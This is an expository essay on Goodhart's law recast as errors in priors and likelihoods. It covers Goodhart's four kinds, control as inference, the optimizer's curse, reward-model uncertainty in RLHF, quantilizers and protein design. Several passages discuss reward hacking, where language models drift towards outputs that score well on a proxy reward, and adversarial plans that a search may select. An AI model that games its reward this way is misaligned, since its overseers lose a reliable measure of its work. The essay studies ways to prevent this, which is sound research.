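# Goodhart's law as a failure of priors and likelihoods

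## The four kinds of Goodhart failure and control as inference

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking a goal once someone optimises the measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when they are used for control. For example, when a hospital restarts the clock on its waiting list, the recorded waiting time falls but patients wait as long as before. The recorded time is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true goal.

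People usually discuss Goodhart's law in terms of an optimiser that maximises a proxy, such as a hand-written reward function. Another family of methods chooses actions by probabilistic inference. The designer specifies how plausible each action is beforehand and how probable success would be under each action, and the method computes how probable each action is given success. Robot planners work this way, and some methods for tuning language models use the same formula. Whether using probabilistic inference instead of maximising a score avoids Goodhart's law depends on the kind of Goodhart failure and on which part of the probabilistic model is wrong.

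### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M. The regulator therefore admits only states of the world in which M exceeds some threshold, and a higher threshold means stronger selection. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising for M destroys the statistical relationship between M and G. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

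Noise alone can cause *regressional* Goodhart. Suppose M equals G plus a random error. A very high M then usually reflects both a high G and a large positive error, so selecting for M also selects for the error. If G and the error are normally distributed around zero with the same spread, a candidate who scores 4 on M has an expected G of only 2. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents who are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give the example of a coach who drafts basketball players by height. Height correlates with ability, but a coach who expects the trend to hold as strongly for the chosen team will predictably be disappointed. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

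*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches regions where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was designed for, so a rule learned in moderate weather that links measured wind to storm damage fails in a hurricane. The learned rule may have been too simple from the start, like a straight line through data that curve only slightly in the observed range, or it may have been right in that range while a different relation holds beyond some boundary.

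A teacher who alters pupils' marks illustrates *causal* Goodhart. Marks and learning go together as long as learning produces the marks, but the teacher raises the marks directly without changing the learning. As Manheim and Garrabrant point out, this failure requires no ignorance. The teacher may understand how marks and learning relate, but changing the marks still breaks the relation. Causal failure arises when someone changes an existing state, whereas regressional and extremal failures can arise when someone only selects among existing states.

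*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and the scheme left more cobras than before. The adversarial case differs from the others in the source of the pressure, since the other agent can work through any of the three mechanisms above. The cobra breeders, for instance, manipulated the metric, much as the teacher did.

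The four kinds of failure often occur together. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that as optimisation increases, regressional failures tend to appear first, followed by causal, extremal and then adversarial ones. They also warn against assuming that a fix for one kind will fix the others.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose that one in five cars on a used-car market is sound and the rest have a hidden fault. A garage passes 90% of the sound cars it inspects and 30% of the faulty ones. A buyer picks a car, and the garage passes it. The *prior* is the probability of each possibility before the inspection, 20% for sound and 80% for faulty. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence, here a pass, under each possibility, 90% if the car is sound and 30% if it is faulty. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which gives 0.18 for sound and 0.24 for faulty, and then rescales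 the results to add up to one. The pass therefore raises the probability that the car is sound from 20% to 43%, but the *posterior* probability that it is faulty is still 57%.

Either input, the prior or the likelihood, may be wrong. If only one car in twenty is sound, the right posterior is 14%. If the prior is right but the garage passes 60% of faulty cars, the right posterior is 27%. A buyer who keeps records of how the cars turn out can correct both inputs.

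A mistake is harder to correct when the buyer's model leaves out a possibility entirely. Suppose some cars on the market have been through a flood but pass every inspection after a good clean, and the buyer's model has no category for them. After a flooded car passes five independent inspections, the buyer's posterior probability that it is sound reaches 98%, and a sixth pass would raise it further. *Which misspecifications persist*, a paper on learning in economics, defines a model as *misspecified* when the prior beliefs rule out the process that actually generates the data, as the buyer's do here. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the inspections show. *Realizability* is the assumption that the prior gives the true process a probability above zero.

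Demski and Garrabrant set out what depends on realizability. Even without it, if a hypothesis has prior probability p, the Bayesian's total logarithmic prediction loss exceeds that hypothesis's own loss by at most log(1/p), however long the run of evidence. For the hypothesis "sound", with a prior of 20%, that comes to about 1.6 nats. But this guarantee covers only predictions of the evidence. Without realizability, the posterior may oscillate forever, the stated probabilities may not match the real frequencies, and estimates of hidden quantities may be bad. This last problem matters because someone who chooses actions usually depends on the hidden quantity. In the example of the flooded car, the buyer's model gives an 89% probability to a sixth pass after five passes, which is a good prediction, but the model is wrong about what the buyer wants to know.

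### Turning a reward into a likelihood

Bayes' rule can also be used to choose actions if the model includes the reward. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) cites work on this idea from 1997 onwards, and *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (Honda, 2025) traces the version used in robotics to the early 2000s. Honda's tutorial builds on the construction in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018).

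It starts from a prior over actions, which describes default behaviour: how often each action would occur if nobody had stated a goal. The designer then adds an *optimality variable* O, an artificial event that means "this went well". Nobody ever observes O. Its job is to carry the reward into the model, and it does so through the rule

P(O = 1 | a) = exp(r(a) / T)

where r(a) is the reward for action a and T is the *temperature*, a positive number that sets how strongly reward counts. Levine, who leaves the temperature out, concedes that the choice may look peculiar and arbitrary at first. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018), which describes a reinforcement-learning algorithm built on the same likelihood, offers a more intuitive reading of O as the event of succeeding at the task. The right-hand side is a proper probability only if rewards are zero or negative, as *A Survey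 of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. When rewards have an upper limit this costs nothing, because the designer can subtract the largest reward from all of them, and the constant cancels in the next step.

That step is to condition on O = 1, that is, to apply Bayes' rule as though someone had observed success:

P(a | O = 1) ∝ P(a) × exp(r(a) / T)

The posterior over actions is proportional to (∝) the prior times the exponentiated reward, so these products must be rescaled to add up to one.

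For example, a courier might normally take the main road on 70% of trips, a side street on 25% and an unpaved track on 5%. Roadworks have now slowed the main road. The reward, minus the expected delay in hours, is −2 for the main road, −1 for the side street and 0 for the track. At temperature 1, multiplying each route's usual share by the exponential of its reward gives 0.70 × exp(−2) = 0.095, 0.25 × exp(−1) = 0.092 and 0.05 × exp(0) = 0.050. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the third row of the table. At temperature 0.25, the exponents are multiplied by four.

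| | Main road | Side street | Unpaved track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Prior | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Posterior at temperature 1 | 40.0% | 38.9% | 21.1% |
| Posterior at temperature 0.25 | 0.4% | 8.4% | 91.2% |

At a very high temperature, the posterior is close to the prior. As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability moves to the action with the highest reward, which is ordinary maximisation. A lower temperature therefore means stronger optimisation. Honda derives the same posterior as the best compromise between low expected cost and a small KL divergence from the prior, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

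The exponential is a modelling choice, and a likelihood with a different shape can produce different behaviour from the same rewards. Honda mentions a method that uses a threshold instead, so that an action either counts as a success or does not. If the courier counts any delay of up to an hour as a success, the posterior is 83% for the side street and 17% for the track, at every temperature.

The other is that, as Levine points out, a designer can always use a uniform prior and move any preference among actions into the reward. At temperature 1, the courier's 5% prior on the track has the same effect as adding log(0.05), or about −3.0, to the track's reward. So whether a given error is in the prior or in the likelihood depends partly on how the designer chooses to write the model.

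When a task has many steps, the posterior covers whole sequences of states and actions. It weights each sequence by the probability that the world would produce it, multiplied by the exponential of its total reward. Working backwards from the last step, the calculation finds the probability, for each state and action, that everything from there on goes well. The logarithm of that probability behaves like the value functions of reinforcement learning, but with a soft maximum in place of the usual hard one. Levine warns that when the world includes chance events, the method overestimates the probability of lucky outcomes. Tolpin avoids this by weighting each complete policy by its expected return.

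### What a wrong reward becomes

Taking logarithms of the rule for O gives log P(O = 1 | a) = r(a) / T, so the reward divided by the temperature is a log-likelihood. An error in the reward is therefore an error in a probabilistic model.

Suppose the courier's planner took the track's delay from a map, but the track is under water. The true delay is three hours, so the true reward is −3 and the planner's figure is too high by 3. Because the error is in an exponent, it multiplies the track's weight by exp(3), about 20, at temperature 1 and by exp(12), about 163,000, at temperature 0.25. The planner's estimate of the average reward rises from −1.65 under the prior to −1.19 at temperature 1 and −0.09 at temperature 0.25. The true average falls from −1.80 to −1.82 and then to −2.83, so Goodhart's law applies here even though the model contains no explicit maximisation.

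*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives nearly the same account of failure in language models, in which optimisation moves probability towards outputs that score well on the proxy reward but worse on the true one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a general version, splitting the reward into a true part and a spurious part that human raters happened to favour. Exponentiating the reward turns this sum into a product, so the spurious part enters the posterior as an extra factor. The paper constructs a two-point example in which tuning a model on human preferences lowers the rate of acceptable answers, even though the reward looked predictive during training.

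The courier's prior did help, because the habit of avoiding the flooded track carries some of the information that the reward lacks. A pure maximiser would take the track every time, whereas under the posterior at temperature 1 the courier takes it on about a fifth of trips. If the courier had normally taken the track, the same formula would have made matters worse.

### From Goodhart failures to defects in a model

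If the reward is part of a model, each kind of Goodhart failure ought to correspond to something wrong with the model or with the way someone queries it. The proposed mapping is this:

- Regressional: the prior, or the model of the noise, has the wrong spread.
- Extremal: the likelihood comes from one region, and optimisation applies it in another.
- Causal: the method conditions on a variable where it should intervene.
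- Adversarial: the model assumes a fixed process behind the data, while someone is responding to the model's use.

The used-car market contains all four kinds of Goodhart failure. Suppose a buyer believes that one car in five is sound, but the truth is one in twenty. The buyer expects 43% of the cars that pass to be sound, but only 14% are. This is the simplest form of regressional disappointment, and a correct prior prevents it. Demski and Garrabrant describe a case in which the correct model also improves the choice. The goal value is normally distributed with variance 1, and the proxy is off by exactly 10, equally likely to be too high or too low. Given two options with proxy values 9.2 and −8.5, a maximiser picks the first. But 9.2 almost certainly means a true value of −0.8, and −8.5 a true value of 1.5. The gain is often smaller. When every option has the same kind of normally distributed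 noise, correcting the estimates does not change their order, so the chooser picks the same option with a more accurate expectation of its value.

The flooded cars are the extremal case, since the pass rates of 90% and 30% came from ordinary cars. A broad enough prior would in principle cover floods too. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that it would in practice, because optimisation selects proposals that score well under the particular prior being used, and so tends to find the ones whose faults that prior misses.

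For the causal case, suppose the buyer prints a pass certificate at home. This certificate carries no evidence about the car, so the right answer is the prior's 20%. Conditioning on the certificate as if it were an observation would still give 43%, which is wrong because the buyer set it from outside. Causal inference calls this an *intervention*, written do(pass). Demski and Garrabrant's example is a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. Knowing exactly how often umbrellas and rain go together doesn't prevent this mistake. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a conference talk on the metrics that stand in for what AI developers care about, points out that a correlation between such a metric and its target doesn't show whether pushing the metric further will keep improving the target.

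In the adversarial case, sellers learn what the garage checks and repair only those parts, until faulty cars pass as often as sound ones. A pass is then no evidence of a car's condition, and the true figure is again 20%, but a buyer who relies on last year's pass rates still computes 43%. The opponent can also be a plan or program. Demski and Garrabrant argue that some candidates in a sufficiently rich space of plans or programs will themselves implement adversarial strategies, and that a search may select them.

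This mapping combines a taxonomy of failures from work on metrics and AI alignment, the optimality variable from robotics and reinforcement learning, and the theory of misspecified models from statistics and economics. *Embedded Agency* links regressional, extremal and causal failures to difficulties for Bayesian agents, and adversarial failure to the hazards of searching a rich space, but does not discuss control as inference. The closest thing to a single account is *Goodhart typology via structure function and randomness*, a post Mateusz wrote at Convergence Analysis. It treats every Goodhart failure as a mistaken inference about a causal diagram. The mistake may be about which variables influence which (structure), how they do so (function), or how the random parts are distributed (randomness). Causal Goodhart becomes an error of structure, extremal Goodhart an error of function, and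 adversarial Goodhart a change in the environment between learning and acting.

Mateusz disagrees with the mapping about regressional Goodhart. He attributes it to a structural problem, a direct path from the action to the measurement that bypasses the goal. He considers misjudging the spread of additive noise fairly harmless because it leaves the best action unchanged. That is true when the noise is the same for every option, but when some options have noisier scores, a wrong spread also changes the ranking, and the mapping's first line then describes a real error in choosing between them.

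### Removed, restated, made worse

Each verdict on a case compares an inference method with a plain maximiser that has the same proxy and the same information.

A failure is *removed* if the inference method avoids it, given a model that the designer could realistically write down, while the maximiser still commits it. Removal always depends on the model, so anyone who calls a failure removed has to say what the model must get right. In *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart. He argues there that the case for an ideal Bayesian escaping every kind of failure rests on the assumption that somebody has already modelled the possibilities well enough, including adversaries and extremes.

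A failure is *restated* if the same error remains under another name, so that a designer who would have written a bad reward now writes a bad likelihood. The *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*, by a group at a 2023 research camp on AI safety, shows how this happens. An agent with ideal beliefs about the error in its proxy can maximise the expected true value without systematic disappointment. A real agent has only an estimate of those beliefs, and the expected value under that estimate is itself a proxy. Goodhart's law applies to this new proxy too, and adding beliefs about the beliefs would only create another one. A failure also counts as restated if the prior limits the damage without correcting the error, as the courier's habit did, because a maximiser could get similar protection by optimising less hard.

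A failure is *made worse* if inference adds a step that creates an error the maximiser would not make or enlarges one it would. For example, conditioning on success leads to optimism about luck, which distorts the choice even when the reward is exactly right.

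## Choosing the best-looking option from noisy estimates

Decision analysts call regressional Goodhart the *optimizer's curse*, a term from Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper of the same name. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate is, on average, worse than estimated.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration, three options are each truly worth zero, and their estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the chooser is disappointed by an average of 0.85. With thirty options the average disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

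The curse weakens when the options' true values differ. The table gives the figures for three options from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced numbers in the original paper that were much too low. For a gap of 1, the original paper gave a disappointment of 0.22.

| Gap between true values, in standard deviations of the noise | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
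|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The argument holds even if the errors are not normally distributed. The estimate of the truly best option is right on average, and the highest estimate is never below it. So the highest estimate is on average at least the best true value, and the chosen option cannot be worth more than that value.

An estimate that is too high need not lead to a bad choice. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman attributes the curse to the over-optimistic estimate, not the decision. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) make this distinction precise for experiments that compare treatments. They define regret as the true value of the best treatment minus that of the chosen one, so regret depends only on which treatment the experimenter picks. In their simulations with two treatments,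 picking the one with the higher raw estimate gave the least regret whenever the treatments differed, although other methods often forecast the winner's value better. However, the two treatments had equally variable outcomes, and ranking by raw estimates is less reliable when one estimate is much noisier than the other.

### Shrinking noisy estimates

Suppose a school authority must choose between two reading programmes. The prior for the true benefit of such a programme, in points on a test, is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In a large trial, the estimated benefit of programme A is 3, with a noise variance of 1. In a trial with a ninth as many pupils, the estimated benefit of programme B is 4, with a noise variance of 9. If the authority ranks the programmes by these estimates, it picks B.

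Write v for a programme's true benefit, x for its estimate and s for the noise variance. The prior is proportional to exp(−v²/2) and the likelihood to exp(−(x − v)²/(2s)). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which adds the exponents, and completing the square gives

−v²/2 − (x − v)²/(2s) = −½ × (1 + 1/s) × (v − x/(1 + s))² + terms without v

The posterior is therefore another normal distribution, with mean x/(1 + s) and variance s/(1 + s). Statisticians call the step from x to x/(1 + s) *shrinkage*, because it moves the estimate towards the prior mean, and moves it further when the estimate is noisier. For a prior with mean m and variance t, the posterior mean is m + (x − m) × t/(t + s).

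| | Estimate | Noise variance in the model | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Programme B | 4 | 9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Programme B, wrong noise variance | 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

With the right noise variances, the choice flips to A.

Smith and Winkler explain that the cure works by conditioning on the estimate rather than the true benefit. An unbiased estimate is right on average over repeated trials of a programme with a given true benefit. But the authority knows the estimate, not the true benefit, so it needs the average true benefit of programmes with that estimate, which is the posterior mean. Choosing the highest posterior mean adds no bias, because the choice depends only on the estimates and the posterior is already conditioned on them.

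Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, prove a version of this for online experiments at Meta. If each experiment tests a different change, and the prior correctly describes how the changes vary, the posterior needs no extra correction for carrying forward only the successful experiments. An analyst who tests one change many times and keeps only the successful runs does need a correction. In the reading example, using inference instead of ranking by raw estimates removes the failure, provided that the prior and both noise variances are right.

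In practice, those inputs are themselves estimates. Mudd and colleagues checked their method on 167 experiments that Meta had later repeated on new samples. The average error, measured against the repeat results in thousandths, was 1.280 for the raw estimates and 1.121 after ordinary shrinkage. In simulations, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction at all when the true effects had a much heavier tail than the normal prior allowed.

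The team's own method reduced the error to 1.012. It gives each experiment a separate prior variance that grows with the square of the estimate, so very large estimates hardly shrink. That works when large estimates come from real effects. If the measurement error has the heavy tail instead, the largest estimates are the least reliable, but the method still hardly shrinks them. An estimate of 40 for programme B would shrink to 39.1 under this method, compared with 4 under the original prior.

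*SAGE* (2026), a paper on automatic search for better language-model prompts, applies ordinary shrinkage after selection. In each cycle, the search promotes the prompt with the largest measured improvement. Chaining these improvements gives a total gain of 29.4%, which the paper describes as optimistically biased. The measurement noise is larger than the spread of true effects, so shrinkage substantially reduces each promoted prompt's estimated gain. The correction changes the reported gain but does not change which prompts the search promoted.

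The last row of the table shows the effect of assuming the wrong noise variance. If the authority assumes B's trial is as precise as A's, B's posterior mean becomes 2 and the authority chooses B again. It expects 2 but gets 0.4 on average, when A would have given 1.5. Any assumed noise variance below about 1.67 for B's trial leads to the same mistake. The prior variance matters much less here, since the authority could set it anywhere up to 23 and still choose A.

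Testing more programmes makes the disappointment larger. Suppose the authority runs small trials like B's and again assumes a noise variance of 1. It will expect about 2.4 from the best-looking of ten programmes but get 0.5 on average. With a thousand programmes, it will expect 5.1 and get 1.0. This is the optimizer's curse again, but with the error in the likelihood instead of the score.

### Putting the uncertainty into the optimality variable

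So far the inference has only estimated the benefits, and a separate step has picked the programme with the highest posterior mean. A designer who uses inference-based control might put the uncertain benefit directly into the optimality variable. The probability of success is then an average over the beliefs about the reward:

P(O = 1 | a) = E[exp(r(a) / T)]

Matching this to the rule for a known reward shows that the method behaves as though the reward were

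effective reward = T × log E[exp(r / T)]

The exponential curve bends upwards, so a possible gain raises the average by more than an equal possible loss lowers it. The effective reward is therefore never below the mean. If the belief is a normal distribution, the effective reward equals the mean plus variance/(2T), so at low temperatures the variance term can outweigh the mean.

| | Posterior mean | Effective reward at temperature 1 | Effective reward at temperature 0.1 |
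|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 1.5 | 1.75 | 4.0 |
| Programme B | 0.4 | 0.85 | 4.9 |

At temperature 0.1, B wins again, even though the prior and the noise variances are correct. If both programmes have equal prior probability, the posterior odds are about 8,000 to 1 in favour of B. The ranking changes at a temperature of about 0.18.

The reversal happens because conditioning on success also changes the beliefs about the programmes. Under the model, success is much more probable if the benefit was large, so conditioning on it treats success as evidence of a large benefit, even though nobody has observed a success. At temperature 0.1, this raises the expected benefit of A from 1.5 to 6.5 and of B from 0.4 to 9.4. B's rises more because the trial ruled out a large benefit less firmly for B than for A.

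The designer can avoid the reversal by using the posterior mean as the reward, so that averaging comes before exponentiating. The weights are then exp(1.5 / T) for A and exp(0.4 / T) for B, which favour A at every temperature. Tolpin uses the same order when weighting complete policies by their expected return. Inference therefore makes this failure worse, because a maximiser with the same posterior means would have chosen A.

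Some methods use the optimistic formula on purpose. K-learning, a reinforcement-learning method examined in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020), gives uncertain actions a higher score so that the agent tries them and learns their value. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) describes the same score as a risk-seeking utility that converts uncertainty into value at a rate set by the temperature. The bonus makes sense when the agent can try again. After 81 trials of B's size, the posterior variance of B would be 0.1, and its bonus at temperature 0.1 would have fallen from 4.5 to 0.5. This reasoning does not justify the bonus for an authority that chooses once and then lives with the result.

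Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the optimistic formula for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers tune a language model with a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which responses people would prefer. An uncertain reward model raises the same problem as the small reading trial. To prevent the language model from exploiting errors in the reward model, Hahami and colleagues recommend a pessimistic counterpart:

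pessimistic reward = −T × log E[exp(−r / T)]

They derive it by imagining an adversary who can replace the designer's beliefs about the reward with worse ones, but incurs a penalty of T for each nat of KL divergence from the original beliefs. The adversary does best by reweighting the probability of each possible reward r by exp(−r / T), which shifts probability towards low rewards. For a normal belief, the result is the mean minus variance/(2T). At temperature 0.1, this gives −1.0 for A and −4.1 for B, so A ranks higher.

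Three existing rules for combining the scores of several reward models are special cases of the same formula. At a very high temperature the formula becomes the average score, and as the temperature approaches zero it becomes the lowest score. When the beliefs are normally distributed, it is exactly the average minus a multiple of the variance. Designers usually tune that multiple by hand, but Hahami and colleagues set it to 1/(2T), where T is the coefficient on the KL penalty in the training objective. They use one value for simplicity and acknowledge that caution about rewards and the penalty for leaving the base policy could be set separately.

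The paper reports no training experiments. Its one numerical illustration is an ensemble of ten reward models, eight of which give a suspect response a high score while two give it a low one. As the temperature falls, the exact formula's value moves from the average score toward the lowest, but the normal approximation drops below the lowest score. For example, if the eight high scores are 1 and the two low scores are 0, the exact value at temperature 0.1 is 0.16 and the approximation gives −0.09. Even so, Hahami and colleagues recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, which have too few models to reveal the finer shape of the distribution. With five reward models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

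Pessimism can also lead to a worse choice when the beliefs are right. Suppose a third programme has a posterior mean of 2 and the same posterior variance as B. It is the best choice on average, but at temperature 0.1 its pessimistic reward is −2.5, so the pessimistic rule ranks it below A. The rule protects against errors in the model by giving up some expected benefit.

That protection depends on the variance reflecting the real uncertainty. Suppose the authority again assumes that B's noise variance is 1. Both programmes then have a posterior variance of 0.5, the penalties are equal, and B wins at every temperature. Ensembles have a similar weakness, because reward models that share an error will agree and so incur no penalty. Hahami and colleagues therefore make calibration a precondition. They point out that the usual training loss treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same,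 which degrades the reward model's calibration. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which subtracts an uncertainty penalty when picking the best of several sampled responses, likewise depends on an uncertainty estimate that is higher for unfamiliar responses.

### Whether Bayes beats regressional Goodhart

Muehlhauser called the Bayesian solution to the optimizer's curse "rather straightforward", and Demski once held a similar view. *Robust Delegation*, the part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) *Embedded Agency* that deals with handing goals to a successor, argues that a Bayes estimate eliminates predictable disappointment, provided that someone can compute it and realizability holds.

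Demski's retraction in *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?* depends on what "predictable" means. An agent's posterior mean is always the best available forecast by its own prior, whatever that prior is. The guarantee therefore covers even the authority that has the wrong noise variance. By that authority's own model, programmes with B's trial result are worth 2 on average, so it has no reason to expect disappointment, but anyone with a record of how such programmes turned out would predict 0.4.

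Demski therefore asks for *calibration*, which means that nobody should be able to improve the forecasts by systematically raising or lowering them according to their size. The authority's forecasts fail this test for small trials, where it forecasts x/2 but the true average is x/10. Dividing each of those forecasts by five would correct them. A forecaster who keeps records can discover this adjustment without knowing the noise variance, but a Bayesian whose model fixes the noise variance at 1 will never make it, because realizability fails.

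Neither calibration nor Bayesian reasoning therefore guarantees the other. Demski's example of a calibrated method that is not straightforwardly Bayesian is logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. He also doubts that averaging over several imperfect candidate rewards solves the problem, since the average is also imperfect.

Demski notes that calibration comes from experience, so it offers little protection for extreme values that the agent has rarely met. It also doesn't guarantee a good choice. An authority that forecast a benefit of 0 for every new programme would be perfectly calibrated under the prior, but its forecasts would not help it choose between A and B.

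The *AISC team report* illustrates how much an ideal belief distribution would have to contain. In one of its toy examples, the errors are normally distributed, but their standard deviation varies randomly between options and the agent does not know it. The expected true value first rises with the score and then falls back towards the prior mean, because a very high score is evidence of a noisy measurement. The reading programmes show the same effect if the authority knows only that half of all trials have a noise variance of 1 and half have 9. An estimate of 3 then has an expected benefit of 0.62, while an estimate of 4 has only 0.53. In another of the team's examples, the errors cluster around three different values, and the expected true value rises and falls in the middle of the score range as well as at the top.

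The AISC team doubts that a real agent could have beliefs this accurate. Good actions are often far from the ones designers have data on, so the agent has to rely on its prior about where to trust the proxy. It may also have no reliable way to correct its beliefs about values once it is in use.

The team therefore looked at *soft optimisation*, which deliberately avoids always picking the highest-scoring action. The standard example, a *quantilizer*, takes a distribution of actions that the designer trusts, keeps the top fraction f by proxy score, and picks one of those at random. If the proxy overestimates by at most c on average across the trusted distribution, it overestimates by at most c/f on average in the top fraction, since in the worst case all the error is there. An average error of 0.1 can therefore grow to 10 in the top 1%. Demski likes how this links knowledge to effort, because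 a designer who knows the true reward more accurately can safely choose a smaller fraction. But the designer still needs a trusted distribution and a bound on its average error, and *Robust Delegation* leaves open how to get either. The AISC team had not finished testing soft optimisation against ordinary Bayesian maximisation when it published its report.

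## Designing proteins with a predictor beyond its training data

A protein is a chain of amino acids, with 20 kinds possible at each position. Four positions allow 160,000 sequences, and most proteins have hundreds of positions, so laboratories can measure only a tiny share of the possibilities. Protein engineers therefore train a statistical model on the sequences they have measured and search for new sequences with high predictions. The sequences with the highest predictions are often far from the measured ones, where the model had no data to correct it. This is extremal Goodhart, with the predicted property as the proxy.

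In *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019) treat the search as an inference problem. They start from a predictor p(y | x), which gives a probability distribution over a property y, such as brightness, for each sequence x. They warn that directly maximising such a predictor can lead to unrealistic sequences, such as proteins that will not fold.

### Conditioning on a high value

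Their method, conditioning by adaptive sampling (CbAS), adds a prior p(x) over sequences. The designer gets this prior by training a generative model, which learns to produce new sequences resembling a given set. The goal is an event S, that the property reaches some threshold γ. It serves the same purpose as the optimality variable, with a threshold in place of the exponential. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution to draw designs from:

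p(x | S) = P(S | x) × p(x) / P(S)

where P(S | x) is the predictor's probability that y is at least γ.

Sampling from this distribution is hard because S is rare. If one sequence in a billion qualifies, a designer who draws from the prior will almost never see one. CbAS therefore approaches the target in rounds, using a second generative model q(x), the search model, which starts as a copy of the prior. Each round has four steps:

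1. Draw a batch of sequences from the search model.
2. Set a temporary threshold at a chosen percentile of their predicted values, so that some of the batch will pass.
3. Give each sequence the weight p(x)/q(x) × P(y ≥ threshold | x).
4. Refit the search model to the weighted sequences.

The threshold rises each round, and the search model moves towards p(x | S). The ratio p(x)/q(x), called an importance weight, corrects for the search model's growing bias towards sequences with high predictions. For example, if the search model draws a sequence 100 times as often as the prior would, the ratio divides that sequence's weight by 100. Without the ratio, the bias would build up each round, and the prior would affect only the starting point.

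Brookes and colleagues first tried this on a one-dimensional problem where the true function has two bumps. They trained one predictor on noisy data from half the range and another on data from the whole range. The half-range predictor kept rising where the true function dropped to zero, so its maximum was in the wrong place. The true function was higher at the peak of p(x | S) than at the predictor's maximum, because the prior gave little weight to the region where the predictor was misleading. With the full-range predictor, the method also settled near a true local maximum. In both cases, the search model was close to the exact answer after 50 rounds of 100 samples.

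The larger test used 34,256 fluorescent proteins. Nobody could measure every new design, so the test used a regression model fitted to the real data to supply each design's "true" brightness. The predictors were trained on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth, so any bright design was outside the range of their training data. Brookes and colleagues used a single neural network and ensembles of five and twenty networks as predictors. All three were severely biased on the brighter sequences, so averaging more networks did not remove the bias.

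They compared CbAS with seven other methods, giving each a budget of 10,000 sequences and three runs per predictor. CbAS reached the highest true brightness, and its designs with the highest predicted brightness were also its best. Three of the other methods had no prior, and all three ended up in regions where the predictor was wrong. One of them, design by adaptive sampling (DbAS), is nearly the same as CbAS without the importance weights.

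### When the prior is strong enough

The prior lowers the weight of a region where the predictor is wrong, but it does not correct the prediction there. Suppose the predictor is right about a good region G and too optimistic about a bad region B. More designs come from G than from B only if

p(G) / p(B) > P(S | B) / P(S | G)

where the probabilities on the right are the predictor's. In other words, as the search moves away from the data, the prior must fall faster than the predictor's error grows.

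Suppose sequences can be near the training data, at its edge, or far from it, and the predictor assumes normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Its predictions are accurate in the first two regions. Far from the data, it predicts a mean of 4, but no sequence there folds, so the true chance of success is zero.

| | Near the data | Edge of the data | Far from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
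| Predicted mean | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Predicted chance of reaching 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 97.7% |
| Share of designs, threshold 2 | 55.1% | 42.3% | 2.6% |
| Predicted chance of reaching 4 | 0.003% | 0.135% | 50% |
| Share of designs, threshold 4 | 4.3% | 20.2% | 75.5% |

At a threshold of 2, the predictor favours the far region over the edge by a factor of 6, but the prior favours the edge by a factor of 99. The condition holds, and about 8% of the designs succeed, compared with 3.6% of sequences from the prior. A maximiser would choose the far region and never succeed. At a threshold of 4, the predictor favours the far region by a factor of 370, which is more than the prior can offset. The predicted success rate is 38%, but only 0.03% of the designs succeed.

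CbAS aims for the higher threshold. When the goal is to maximise a property, Brookes and colleagues define S by the predictor's highest mean prediction, which here is 4. In practice the threshold rises only as far as the predictions for sampled sequences, so a search that never draws a far sequence will stop at a lower one.

A predictor with high uncertainty far from its training data does not solve this. Suppose it gives the far region a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. The predicted chance of reaching 4 is then 16%, still over a hundred times the chance at the edge, and the far region gets 49% of the designs. Conditioning on a rare success favours uncertain options, just as it favoured the reading programme with the smaller trial.

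The designer therefore has to write a prior that is small wherever the score is wrong, instead of a score that is right everywhere. Restricting a maximiser to sequences near the training data would give similar protection.

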